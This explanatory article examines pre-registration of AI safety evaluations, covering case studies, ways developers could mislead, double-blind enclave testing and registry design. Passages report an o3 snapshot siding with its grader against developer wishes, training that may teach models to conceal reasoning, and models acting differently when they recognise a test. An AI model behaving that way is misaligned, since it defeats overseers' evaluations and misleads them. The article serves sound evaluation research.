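Gringras had also predicted how particular benchmarks would respond, and only one of those four predictions held. The worst miss was on the truthfulness questions, which were meant to be a control that the software wouldn't affect. Splitting the questions cut the share of correct answers from 83.5% to 64.2%. Without a pre-registered plan, Gringras could easily have presented the drop in truthfulness as predictable.

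Much of the damage seems to occur because the software usually drops the answer options when it splits multiple-choice questions into parts. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

### How the scoring method reversed a finding

Under the plan, an AI judge would decide whether a model had correctly refused or answered a request. An earlier version of the paper instead used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

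Gringras later returned to the registered judge and compared five exploratory findings under both methods. The phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. On one measure, the program showed a 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek's model, while the judge showed a 3.6-point rise. The rate of information leaking through the intermediate steps was 39.3% under the program and 4.4% under the judge. The program tended to misclassify long-winded reasoning as partial compliance with a harmful request.

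Gringras switched methods despite the registration, but the registration specified the method that the paper should have used, so anyone who compared the two documents could have spotted the switch. The registered judge can also be wrong. A second AI judge agreed with it in about 95% of the cases checked, but two AI models can make the same mistake.

### What else departed from the plan

The paper's log lists nine deviations, four of which Gringras has since corrected. The remaining five include a sixth model, a different statistical method, and an answer-length limit that was too low because of a configuration error.

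The most relevant deviation from the plan concerns the 29 analytic choices. The plan was to rerun the analysis under roughly 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of choices, but the main check covered 18 combinations and varied only three of the choices. Splitting questions lowered safety in all 18, so that result looks solid. The result for the critic set-up is shakier, because the main analysis found a slight decline in safety while 74.2% of the analyses in a broader exploratory check found a significant improvement. A developer selling a product with a built-in critic could have picked any of the favorable analyses and reported it truthfully.

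Gringras registered a second plan, for a follow-up experiment, and kept to it less closely than the first. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 questions also appear in the main study. Gringras also didn't run the registered statistical tests, and labels the results descriptive.

Comparing a paper with its plan doesn't reveal every error. The March 2026 version of the paper reported that all three kinds of software made models less sycophantic. The October revision excludes 2,000 answers on sycophancy that came from the wrong Gemini model and 66 that came from the wrong prompts. In the revised results, only the critic set-up shows a clear improvement. Comparing the plan with the first version wouldn't have revealed the use of the wrong model, because the plan named the right one.

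### Committing before the model exists

Gringras tested models that were already available, so readers can't rule out private trial runs before registration. Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by registering their test before the models were released.

They studied research in which an AI model does the measuring, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public chatbots didn't exist then, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged on which of the two days the person ate fewer calories. They should pick the later day about half the time.

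Thomas and colleagues then acted as a dishonest researcher looking for a false result. They tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, randomness, and how many items the model saw at once. They counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues tried these configurations on 14 existing models and filed their plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible new model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the most recent model before it, six failed on Grok 4.20. They then tested five later models and labelled those results exploratory.

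The paper's main result is that 73.9% of hacks on the reviews and 72.7% of those on the diaries failed on the next model. These figures pool all 20 models, so they rest largely on results that predate the plan. The registered evidence comes from seven configurations and one model.

Many of the hacks were also very mild. A fair coin tossed 100 times will come up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a result on the diaries becomes statistically significant at 59%, and only 2 of the 44 diary hacks in their published table reached that level. A configuration that had hacked one model on the diaries hacked the next one 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all usable diary runs. Most of these hacks were probably luck, which testing on a fresh model should remove.

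In the peer reviews, by contrast, 26% of hacks carried over to the next model, although only 12% of all usable runs were hacks. Some configurations seem to have pushed several models in the same direction, and pre-registration is less effective against those.

The study departed from its plan in one small way by testing GPT-5.4, which wasn't on the list of pilot models because OpenAI had released it shortly before the filing date. Without GPT-5.4, the published table gives five failures out of six configurations instead of six out of seven, so the change made little difference.

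Waiting for a newer model would not alone have given the same protection, because four of the six later models could still be hacked by at least one configuration. On Grok 4.20, 5 of the 22 combinations of task and configuration gave a false result, so a researcher who waited for that model and then tried everything would have found one quickly. The plan helped because it committed the researchers to a configuration before they could search for one that gave a false result.

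This design prevents outside researchers from doing secret early runs, because they can't test a model before they have access to it. The delay is short, since the median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days. But xAI's own staff could have run Grok 4.20 before 25 March. A developer testing its own model would have to file the plan before training the model to give readers the same assurance. A developer's next model may also resemble its last one. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each company's models separately, at least 50% of hacks still failed on the next model, but some of those groups were very small.

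### AI help for laboratory novices

The third study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The tasks were modelled on the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

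The registered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The researchers also registered a statistical analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. This is later than registering it before any data exist, but it still prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the difference they want, as long as they really don't know the groups.

| Result | How the paper labels it | With AI | Internet only | Outcome |
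|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Pre-registered primary outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference |
| Growing cells, all participants | Secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | Secondary outcome | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant |
| Success on a typical task | Post-hoc analysis | | | 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 |

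Each row could have been the headline of a different paper. A company that wanted to reassure people could have reported only that novices with AI did slightly worse. A campaigner could have reported only the significant improvement in growing cells or the 42% increase in success. Hong and colleagues published all four results. They added the analysis behind the 42% estimate because so few participants had finished the tasks, and they labelled it as post-hoc in both the abstract and the heading above it. The estimate's range includes no effect, so it is more a reason to run a larger trial than a finding to rely on.

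But the registered result isn't very informative either, because it comes from nine people, four with AI and five without. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6 times. By a rough calculation, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI had at least tripled the completion rate.

Other results also hinted at some benefit. In an analysis that went beyond their registered milestones, Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

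In this trial, the unregistered analysis was less reassuring than the registered one, whereas the usual worry is that researchers use unregistered analyses to find something exciting. A developer that published only the registered measure would have followed the rules of pre-registration while giving readers the most reassuring number in the table.

### Sixty small systems and a broken embargo

The fourth study, Marincat's *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), has the most detailed plan and the most awkward admission. Marincat built 60 systems, each a chain of four calls to a small language model that pass messages to one another to solve arithmetic problems. The study tested whether a system copes better with new combinations of familiar steps if each part can read only its own instructions.

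An earlier study by Marincat missed one of its registered pass marks, with a median accuracy of 69.88% against a required 70%. Marincat still counts that study as a failure. Without a registered plan, most researchers would have called it a success, since nobody would have known that 70% was required.

For the new study, at least 11 of 12 matched pairs had to favour the restricted systems by 20 percentage points, on both two-step and three-step problems. All 12 did, and the median advantage was about 85 points.

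The plan also kept Marincat from making a bigger claim, that restricting what each part of a system reads does more than tell it which job is its own. The unrestricted systems had labels showing which instructions belonged to which part, so poor results would have supported this claim only if the systems had followed the labels. The plan required a check that they did, and all 12 failed it. Marincat therefore leaves the question open.

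The departure from the pre-registered plan was that the final tests ran too early. They were supposed to wait until all 60 systems had finished training, so that early results couldn't influence later decisions. But the software tested each system as soon as it was ready, and 59 of the 60 tests ran before the last system had finished training. Marincat saw summaries of the results.

A correction then made this look worse. The program that compiled the results had stopped because a registered file listed 1,224 questions for one test instead of 2,448. Marincat, who had already seen the results, fixed the number and filed the correction 33 seconds before the program that gave the official verdict started.

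The change probably did no harm. The program used that number only to check that the files were consistent, and the scores had always covered all 2,448 questions. Marincat reported all 60 planned systems, and even the narrowest win on the main comparison was 39 points, well above the required 20. An early look alone would not produce a gap that large by accident.

Without the plan, readers would have learned none of this. Testing each system when it is ready is normal, and it counted as a fault here only because Marincat had promised to wait. The disclosure still depends heavily on the author's honesty. Outside archives hold copies of the original plan, but the times of the correction and the verdict come from the project's own records. Marincat also admits losing the records of some checks on the rented computers.

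### Plans from the developers themselves

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) ran a pre-registered audit of academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when the testing took place. Without that date, readers can't tell whether a registered plan came before the testing. Gringras and Salahshoor also report that one of their registered hypotheses failed.

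There is little evidence on whether any frontier developer has published a dated plan before testing its own model. Gringras describes pre-registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation, and none of the three developer reports that Reed and colleagues scored met the criterion that covers it. Neither source is a systematic search of developers' documents, so a published plan may exist. Developers may also keep dated plans privately, as the UK AI Security Institute does, but then readers of a system card can't check its results against the plan.

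## How could a developer register its plans and still mislead?

A developer could file every plan on time, report every result and still mislead readers. Most of the ways to do this could be accidental as well as deliberate. Larkfield, the invented developer that wants to release Wren 4, serves as the example here.

### Runs that came first and runs that don't count

Larkfield could write three pools of dangerous requests, try all of them on Wren 4 in private, then register a test that uses the pool on which the model did best. The plan's date and the test result would both be genuine.

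Outside review of the plan makes this riskier. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a further check that ties the results to the plan. Each run's log automatically records the version of the test code and any unrecorded changes to it. The published files then list a hash of every log, so readers can confirm that the runs used the registered rules. But Larkfield could still run its private trials with other software or leave their logs out of the published files.

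Nobody can build a model without testing it, so banning private trials wouldn't work. A plan could instead list all earlier runs of the same test or a similar one. Larkfield could still hide runs, but it would have to make a false statement to do so. Test questions that the developer has never seen protect readers better.

Larkfield could also relabel its runs after filing the plan. Suppose it completes all 473 attempts, gets four failures, calls those attempts a pilot, and starts again with fresh requests. If it can restart twice, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%.

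The proper use of pilots is to find broken software and unclear marking rules. Carro and colleagues schedule them after registration and let evaluators adjust the plan in response if they document the changes. They also suggest deciding at the start which tests to use for tracking progress during development and which to save for the final model. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* has entries for which systems the testers piloted and what each pilot was for.

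These rules work only if the developer applies the label before it sees the result. Larkfield could promise to run its pilots on the older Wren 3, with requests from outside the sealed pool. But it might then miss a fault that appears only with the new model, such as an answer format that the scoring software can't read, and it would have to report the repair as a deviation.

### Twenty plans and one result

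If Larkfield files 20 plans, each with its own pool of requests, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 64% chance of passing at least one test. A registry that is supposed to list a result for every plan would show the other 19 plans, unless Larkfield marks them "withdrawn before testing".

Random checks would make it risky for a developer to hide a test by withdrawing its plan. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that journals, conferences and funders pick papers and projects at random and check them against the materials their researchers describe. It also proposes a lottery to select some of the more important claims for an outsider to reproduce or attack. If a registry similarly checked one withdrawn plan in ten, it would pick at least one of Larkfield's 19 about 86% of the time. A developer with only one test to hide would escape 90% of the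 time. Checkers would also need the developer's run records, because the registry entry looks the same whether or not the test took place.

### Vague plans and easy tests

Larkfield could register a plan that no result could contradict: "We will use state-of-the-art methods to assess whether Wren 4 provides meaningful help with dangerous viruses, and will apply appropriate safeguards." Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are likewise too general and imprecise to confirm or disprove cleanly.

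A registry could catch many vague plans by asking two outsiders to apply each plan to some invented results. If they can't agree on which results count as a pass, the plan needs more detail. This check could still miss a precise plan for a test that is far too easy, because the outsiders might agree on which results pass.

In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's examples of easy tests. A test on suicide and self-harm that counts only refusals gives top marks to a model that refuses every such conversation and never directs anyone to human help. Single-message tests miss people who extract harmful information gradually, because a model may handle the first message well but provide the information by the fifth. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it agrees to harmful ones.

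Even a respected test can be easy in this sense. MLCommons, the organisation behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, cautions that its prompts are clear-cut by design and are "not real prompts". Such prompts are easier to mark consistently, but probably also easier for a model to recognise as harmful.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent evaluators judge whether a test is large and broad enough, and whether it supports conclusions about cases it didn't include. It finds that existing programmes, including those of METR and the AI Security Institute, do more about this last question than about sample size or how closely the test resembles real use. Independent evaluators would catch a test that is obviously too easy, but they would have more trouble with a harm that nobody has studied, because they wouldn't know what a hard test looks like either.

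### Weak elicitation

A weak elicitation effort is probably the hardest of these problems to solve. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing set-up if it doesn't describe the elicitation. They cite METR's 2024 finding that, on certain multistep tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. A developer that tests a new model with poor tools could therefore report little progress when there has been a lot.

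A registered testing budget can still be too small. Larkfield has filed a budget of 320 hours (four testers with 80 hours each), so it can't stop after 20 hours just because no attack has worked yet. But suppose that finding a method that reliably beats Wren 4's safeguards takes an average of 1,000 hours, and that success is equally likely in every hour. Larkfield's testers then have about a 27% chance of finding one. If outsiders spend 10,000 hours on the released model, they are almost certain to find one.

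| Average time to find a working attack | Larkfield finds one in 320 hours | Outsiders find one in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 27% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 hours | 3% | 63% |

Larkfield would need about 3,000 hours, more than nine times its budget, to have a 95% chance of finding the 1,000-hour attack. It also cannot know beforehand which row of the table applies. The real gap could be wider because attackers can share methods.

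One answer is to match the testing effort to the attackers the developer is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that promises to do this. Its testers may train the model further, optimise the prompts, combine several AI agents, and connect whatever tools help most, with resources "extrapolated out to those available" to likely attackers. The assessors gave this promise 75%. They wanted to know what resources the developer thinks attackers have, and how much computing power it puts into the extra training. Without such figures, Larkfield could copy the promise into a registered plan and still choose almost any level of effort.

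A more useful plan would first describe the attacker, for example a biology graduate with six months and $50,000, and then explain why the testing budget is a fair substitute for the attacker's resources. Larkfield's testers don't have six months. When they test what Wren 4 knows, they can partly compensate with advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They can't use that version to test the safeguards, because the refusals are part of what they are testing.

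Counting hours also doesn't measure the testers' skill. Larkfield's check on Wren 3 helps, but the testers could pass it by repeating attacks that outsiders have already published, which doesn't show that they can invent new ones. A second, outside team with the same budget would provide better evidence. If that team breaks the safeguards and Larkfield's own testers don't, readers know that the first effort was too weak. If both teams fail, readers have some reassurance, although both may have missed the same method.

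The plan could also let the results determine the budget. Larkfield might register that its testers will continue until 80 hours in a row produce no improvement. That would stop them from quitting while they are still making progress, but 80 hours without improvement may only mean that these four people have run out of ideas.

The registered minimum could become the maximum. If the plan requires only 80 hours of testing, a tester who gets a promising idea in hour 81 has little reason to try it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that checklists can decay into rituals that people keep performing after the substance has gone. It proposes seven safeguards against this, including the random checks, but doesn't claim that they would end the problem.

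The plan should therefore set a minimum level of effort, let testers exceed it, and require them to report any stronger attack they find. In a test for danger, extra attacks can reveal more danger but can't hide any, provided Larkfield reports them separately and doesn't add the failed ones to its 473 attempts.

Even a test run with generous effort becomes outdated as people discover new techniques. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the AI Security Institute treats the result of any one benchmark as a snapshot in time. Larkfield could register a date after release for repeating the test with the methods available by then. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and registering a plan cannot prevent this.

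### Keeping the questions from the developer

If Larkfield knows the 2,000 requests in its pool, it can train Wren 4 to refuse exactly those. The model might then pass without any failures and still answer a reworded version of the same request. This can happen unintentionally, because test questions end up in the huge collections of text that developers use for training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one analysis that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites research in which leaked questions inflated scores more in larger models.

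Public registration can make this worse if the plan includes the questions. Publishing only a hash of the questions hides them from the public, but a developer that wrote them still has them. If an outside tester writes the questions, sending them to the developer's model over the internet normally lets the developer read them, so the tester has to trust the developer's promise not to keep them. The tester could avoid this by running a copy of the model privately, but developers guard their models' weights closely. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

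In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it called double-blind evaluation, in which the tester can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare seeing the questions beforehand to a student peeking at the exam paper, which makes a perfect score mean little.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory while they work. The encryption keys stay inside the hardware, where even the company that runs the data centre can't read them. The chip can also produce a signed hash of the software it is running. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved software can compare the two hashes before sending anything secret.

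This lets two parties that don't trust each other use the same computer. In the traditional example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running only that program, and each send in their balance. The enclave returns only the answer.

An AI test is harder to arrange because the developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, and the tester may want to hide its scoring methods. Neither can approve the other's hidden code if that code might leak its secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list contains basic operations such as addition, and nothing that can send data out of the enclave.

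A test then goes as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both parties request the signed hash and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and any scoring code.
4. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
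5. The enclave puts the questions to the model and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should get it.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material,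 namely the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with public components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it or confine it to the approved list. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its published source code. Google's own services sign and verify the report that shows each party what the enclave is running. The guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against the user, but here the cloud company also owned the model.

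These are limits of a first attempt, and a tester could reduce the last one by renting an enclave from a different company. The extra computing should be under 5%. The legal agreements and the code review were the slow parts. A bigger model would be harder, because this one fitted on a single graphics processor and the largest models need many.

Google could also have given the tester its model, which is simpler if the developer is willing. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary American government programme, tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, although it does not test them for safety.

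Hidden questions also address private trial runs, because a developer can't rehearse with questions it doesn't have. But a developer that knows the type of question can still train the model for that type. It can also run similar tests of its own after each change to the model and keep the changes that improve the results. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI models, worries about a related cycle in which a developer keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but together they can amount to training the model to conceal its reasoning.

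The pilot did not address selective publication. AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and no safety score for the model was published. Since the parties choose who receives the result, a developer could use the same technology to get a highly trustworthy score and then keep it private.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Larkfield could test the build of 1 March and release the build of 20 March, and the model's behaviour could change a lot in between. MINT Research describes work in which Apollo examined snapshots of an OpenAI o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier snapshot sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late snapshot did so 87% of the time. Apollo had given the snapshots extra training on synthetic documents to bring out this behaviour, so the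 figures don't describe o3 as OpenAI trained it. But a developer that tested the earlier snapshot and released the later one would have reported less than half the released model's rate for that scenario.

A developer can name the model version in one sentence. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gives the model's exact identifier, its settings, and the number of attempts behind each score. The scores measure abilities such as coding, not safety. The identifier ends in "preview", so if Google changes the model before final release, readers will need new results or a reason to think the old ones still apply.

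Larkfield could go further and file a hash of the weights, instructions and filters that it tested. An inspector could then compare it with a hash of what Larkfield runs for customers. The inspector would need a rule for harmless changes, since even these would alter the hash. Apollo wants outsiders to examine snapshots, training data and the developer's decisions throughout training. This could show whether a late change needed a new test, but it requires far more access than most evaluators get.

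### Reporting everything where nobody will look

Suppose Larkfield tests Wren 4 on 12 kinds of harm, with 500 attempts for each. Wren 4 has no failures on eleven of them and 25 on the twelfth, help with altering viruses. Larkfield announces a failure rate of about 0.4% across 6,000 attempts. The 5% rate for altering viruses appears in a table on page 180. Larkfield has reported everything, and the rate it announced is accurate.

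*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that developers report results for each category. A registry could add a one-page summary that lists every registered test in a fixed order, with its pass mark, its result and any deviation from the plan. Larkfield could still omit deviations, as many psychologists do, but an outsider could check the page against the plan in an afternoon.

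A standard summary page doesn't control what the company says in its launch video, and it can't replace the full evidence. Cotra argues that outside scientists should be able to read a report and form their own view of its difficult judgements, instead of trusting the evaluator's verdict. That takes a long document, in which a developer can more easily hide bad news. Readers therefore need both the summary and the full evidence, and the developer shouldn't be free to choose which results go into the summary.

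### Is it too slow?

Some critics object to the work pre-registration requires before testing can start. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators would have to do much of this work later anyway, and that doing it first prevents expensive surprises, such as discovering after collecting the data that they have too little of it for their analysis, or that none of their tasks measures an important ability. Carro and colleagues also point to the AI Security Institute, which uses pre-registration to speed up its work.

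The researchers who proposed the protocol concede that it may take more resources than the alternatives, because evaluators have to keep records throughout. Reusable plans and fewer wasted tests make up for only part of this. The researchers list three situations in which the protocol may do more harm than good: very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine evaluations with established methods and decision rules. It also fits less well when AI isn't the main thing under study, as in trials of how much a model helps people.

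The first item on that list is a problem because safety tests before a launch often have very short timelines, but they are also the kind of high-stakes evidence for which Carro and colleagues think the protocol is most valuable. The objection is partly valid for a first plan, but Larkfield could reuse most of the Wren 4 plan for Wren 5. Waiting for outside reviewers would cause more delay than writing the plan. But review before the results are known is also the feature with the best evidence behind it in psychology, so a developer that skips it to save time may lose much of the benefit.

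The exception for routine tests makes sense for a team checking its own product but would be a mistake for public safety claims, because a developer can run a standard test ten times and publish the best score, or run it and publish nothing. The exception for trials with people is specific to this protocol. Hong and colleagues' biology trial shows that researchers can register such studies in the usual scientific way.

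### Does it discourage exploration?

Testers often discover the most worrying behaviour by following up something odd, which a strict plan might discourage. Carro and colleagues call this objection unfounded. They say a plan restricts nothing and only shows which decisions came first, and that deviations are "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain them clearly.

The reply is right about exploration, but explaining a deviation doesn't always make the result acceptable. Larkfield could explain clearly why it raised its pass mark from one failure to five after getting four, and readers still shouldn't accept the pass. An explanation helps readers judge a change, but it doesn't restore the error rate that the original plan guaranteed.

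Safety tests also need separate rules for good and bad surprises. If an unplanned experiment shows that Wren 4 helps people grow a virus, Larkfield should act on it immediately, even if the model has passed every registered test. If an unplanned experiment suggests that an apparent danger was a false alarm, Larkfield should confirm this in a new registered test. Registration would then restrict exploration very little, although a duty to report could still make some developers reluctant to explore.

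### Do models change faster than plans?

A plan for one model may be out of date when the next appears, so Carro and colleagues designed their protocol as a cycle. Evaluators can make a quick first pass through the planning stages, file the plan, get comments, and revise it. They can also keep the plan in a version-control system such as GitHub, which preserves earlier drafts.

Updating the plan answers most of the objection, as long as each version has a reliable date and the old ones stay visible. A plan can also name a rule for choosing models instead of a particular model. Retesting is the greater burden, but it would exist without registration too. A developer that adjusts its model every week can update a plan in minutes but can't repeat 473 expert-marked conversations each time.

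Sometimes a developer has to change a test because it has become unsafe. Ryan reports that, after incidents involving its own models, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. A developer whose registered plan included web access would have needed to deviate from it, with good reason. It would still need to tell readers that the model had fewer tools than planned, since this may have lowered its score.

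### Is the science too young?

The objection that the science is immature is harder to answer. Cotra writes that researchers have "no settled methods" for finding out whether more capable AI systems might try to weaken human control or take over. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's aims and behaviour match its developers' intentions), but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks the field most needs much more and better evidence, and considers talk of auditing and verification premature. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should invent hypotheses about risk, test them creatively, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

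If nobody knows what to measure, registering a pass mark could make a poor test seem more credible than it is. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* describes a study of a single system in which the test itself produced false verdicts about honesty and later removed them, although the model had stayed the same. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited theory on how to measure what a model can do, as opposed to how it performed on a particular occasion, and little experience with evaluating general-purpose systems. They suggest allowing some flexibility, but that doesn't tell a developer what to measure.

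The objection applies much more to some tests than to others. Larkfield's test measures how often a model gives usable help when people attack its safeguards in listed ways, which is difficult but possible to measure. Agreement on basic practice is also growing. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers guidance on tests that software marks automatically, which it expects to be among the first that new outside evaluators run. A test of whether a model secretly wants to escape human control has no comparable foundation.

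For tests of that kind, Cotra's argument is a good reason to avoid setting a common pass mark yet and to avoid treating a registered pass as proof that a model is safe. It is a weaker reason not to file plans, because testers make more choices when methods are unsettled, and readers have more reason to ask which choices came before the results. Larkfield could register such a test as exploratory, listing its methods, its prediction and the observations that would change its mind, and promise to publish what it finds without calling any result a pass.

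## Who should hold the registry, and what would make developers comply?

Even an excellent plan for Wren 4 protects readers only if someone outside Larkfield can read it, compare it with the results and penalize the company when the two don't match. At least five parties could hold the registry.

| Holder | Who can read the plan | Who compares it with the results | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
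| Public database | Anyone | Anyone who takes the trouble | Only content filed as a hash |
| Government institute | Its own staff | Its own staff | Whatever it decides not to publish |
| EU AI Office | Its staff and any experts it appoints | Its staff | Most of the plan, unless the Office or the developer publishes it |
| Auditor | The audit team | The audit team | Whatever the contract protects |
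| Developer with a dated seal | Nobody, until the developer opens it | Whoever the developer shows it to | Everything, including how many plans exist |

A public database gives the most people a chance to spot a mismatch. Outsiders using public files exposed the false claims in the retracted psychology paper. But a full public entry would reveal Wren 4 to Larkfield's competitors weeks before the launch.

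Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses a similar problem before a developer starts training a model. Companies may regard training dates and expected capabilities as commercially sensitive, because rivals could use them to guess release dates and costs. Belfield would weigh that harm against the public benefit for each item, and give some details only to the company's home government. One item on Belfield's list resembles a registered testing budget: who will evaluate the model, with what resources, and for how many weeks. Outsiders could compare that promise with what happened, at the evaluation stage and again at release. Belfield expects that providing the information would take little extra work, since a company planning a huge training run should already have it.

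A government institute can read the dangerous requests, and its experts can judge whether the requests are too easy. The public then has to trust the institute, which is difficult if its methods are secret. Semafor reports that the White House has talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but doesn't plan to publish the details. The government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and Semafor's columnist agrees that secret tests don't inspire confidence, pointing out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars that way.

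The columnist argues that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to keep the hacking tasks secret, but a weaker one for hiding how many tests the government runs or which results would worry it. A government that hopes to use a model's hacking abilities also has an interest in controlling what the public learns, so it shouldn't be the only body with the record.

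The EU AI Office already receives frameworks and release reports from developers that follow the Code of Practice, so it could add plans to an existing process. An auditor could read as much as the AI Office, but Larkfield would choose the auditor and could take its next plan to a different one, and then nobody would have a complete list of its plans. A dated seal costs almost nothing and reveals nothing, but the problem is worse because only the developer knows how many seals it has made.

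A registry with confidential and public parts would probably work best. Larkfield would file the full plan with a government body that has legal powers. The public entry would give the filing date, claim, pass mark, number of attempts, reporting date and a hash of the rest. Anyone could then count Larkfield's plans and see which results were overdue, while the government's experts checked the dangerous parts. If competition is a concern, the public entry could stay hidden until Larkfield releases or cancels the model. If entries appeared only on release, a cancelled model with alarming results would leave no public trace, even if Larkfield kept using it internally.

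### Fines and refusals

To impose a fine, a regulator has to find the violation, prove it and pursue the company. As of October 2026, the US government had not fined anyone for failing to report clinical trial results. Refusing to publish a paper takes less effort, and medical journals got researchers to register trials by rejecting papers on unregistered ones, although many editors didn't apply the rule consistently. Rejecting papers would put little pressure on AI developers, because they publish their own system cards without needing an editor's approval.

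When a company needs a regulator's decision before it can sell a product, the regulator can also enforce compliance by refusing to consider the application. The refusal keeps the product off the market, so the regulator doesn't have to take the company to court.

### The food companies that have to file first

The EU uses this sanction in food safety. Companies have to show that products such as pesticides, feed additives and "novel foods" are safe before they can sell them. (Novel foods are those that people in the EU didn't eat to a significant degree before May 1997, such as edible insects.) Most of the evidence comes from studies that the companies commission themselves, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) added Article 32b to the general food law, Regulation 178/2002, so that EFSA would know about every study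 a company carried out to support an application. The rule has applied since March 2021 and works like this:

1. The company notifies EFSA of each study's title and scope, the laboratory, the starting date and the planned completion date. Laboratories in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the same study.
2. When the company applies, officials compare the studies in the application with the notifications.
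3. If the application relies on a study that nobody notified, it is invalid unless the company has a valid justification. The company can notify the study late and apply again, but officials won't start checking the new application until six months after that notification.
4. If the company notified a study and then left it out without a valid justification, the application is also invalid. The company has to submit all the notified studies and wait six months.
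5. If EFSA discovers during its assessment that part of a notified study is missing, it stops the clock. The clock starts again six months after the company supplies the data.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on each other, because a company could give notice of ten studies and submit only the best one if step 4 were missing, or give notice of only the best one if step 3 were. The laboratory's separate notice makes it harder to keep an unfavorable study off the list.

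The regulation requires companies to notify studies "without delay". In practice, EFSA counts a notice as late if the study has already begun, according to NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023), a trade-press article. For pesticides, a national authority checks the notifications, which EFSA shares with it on a need-to-know basis, according to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023).

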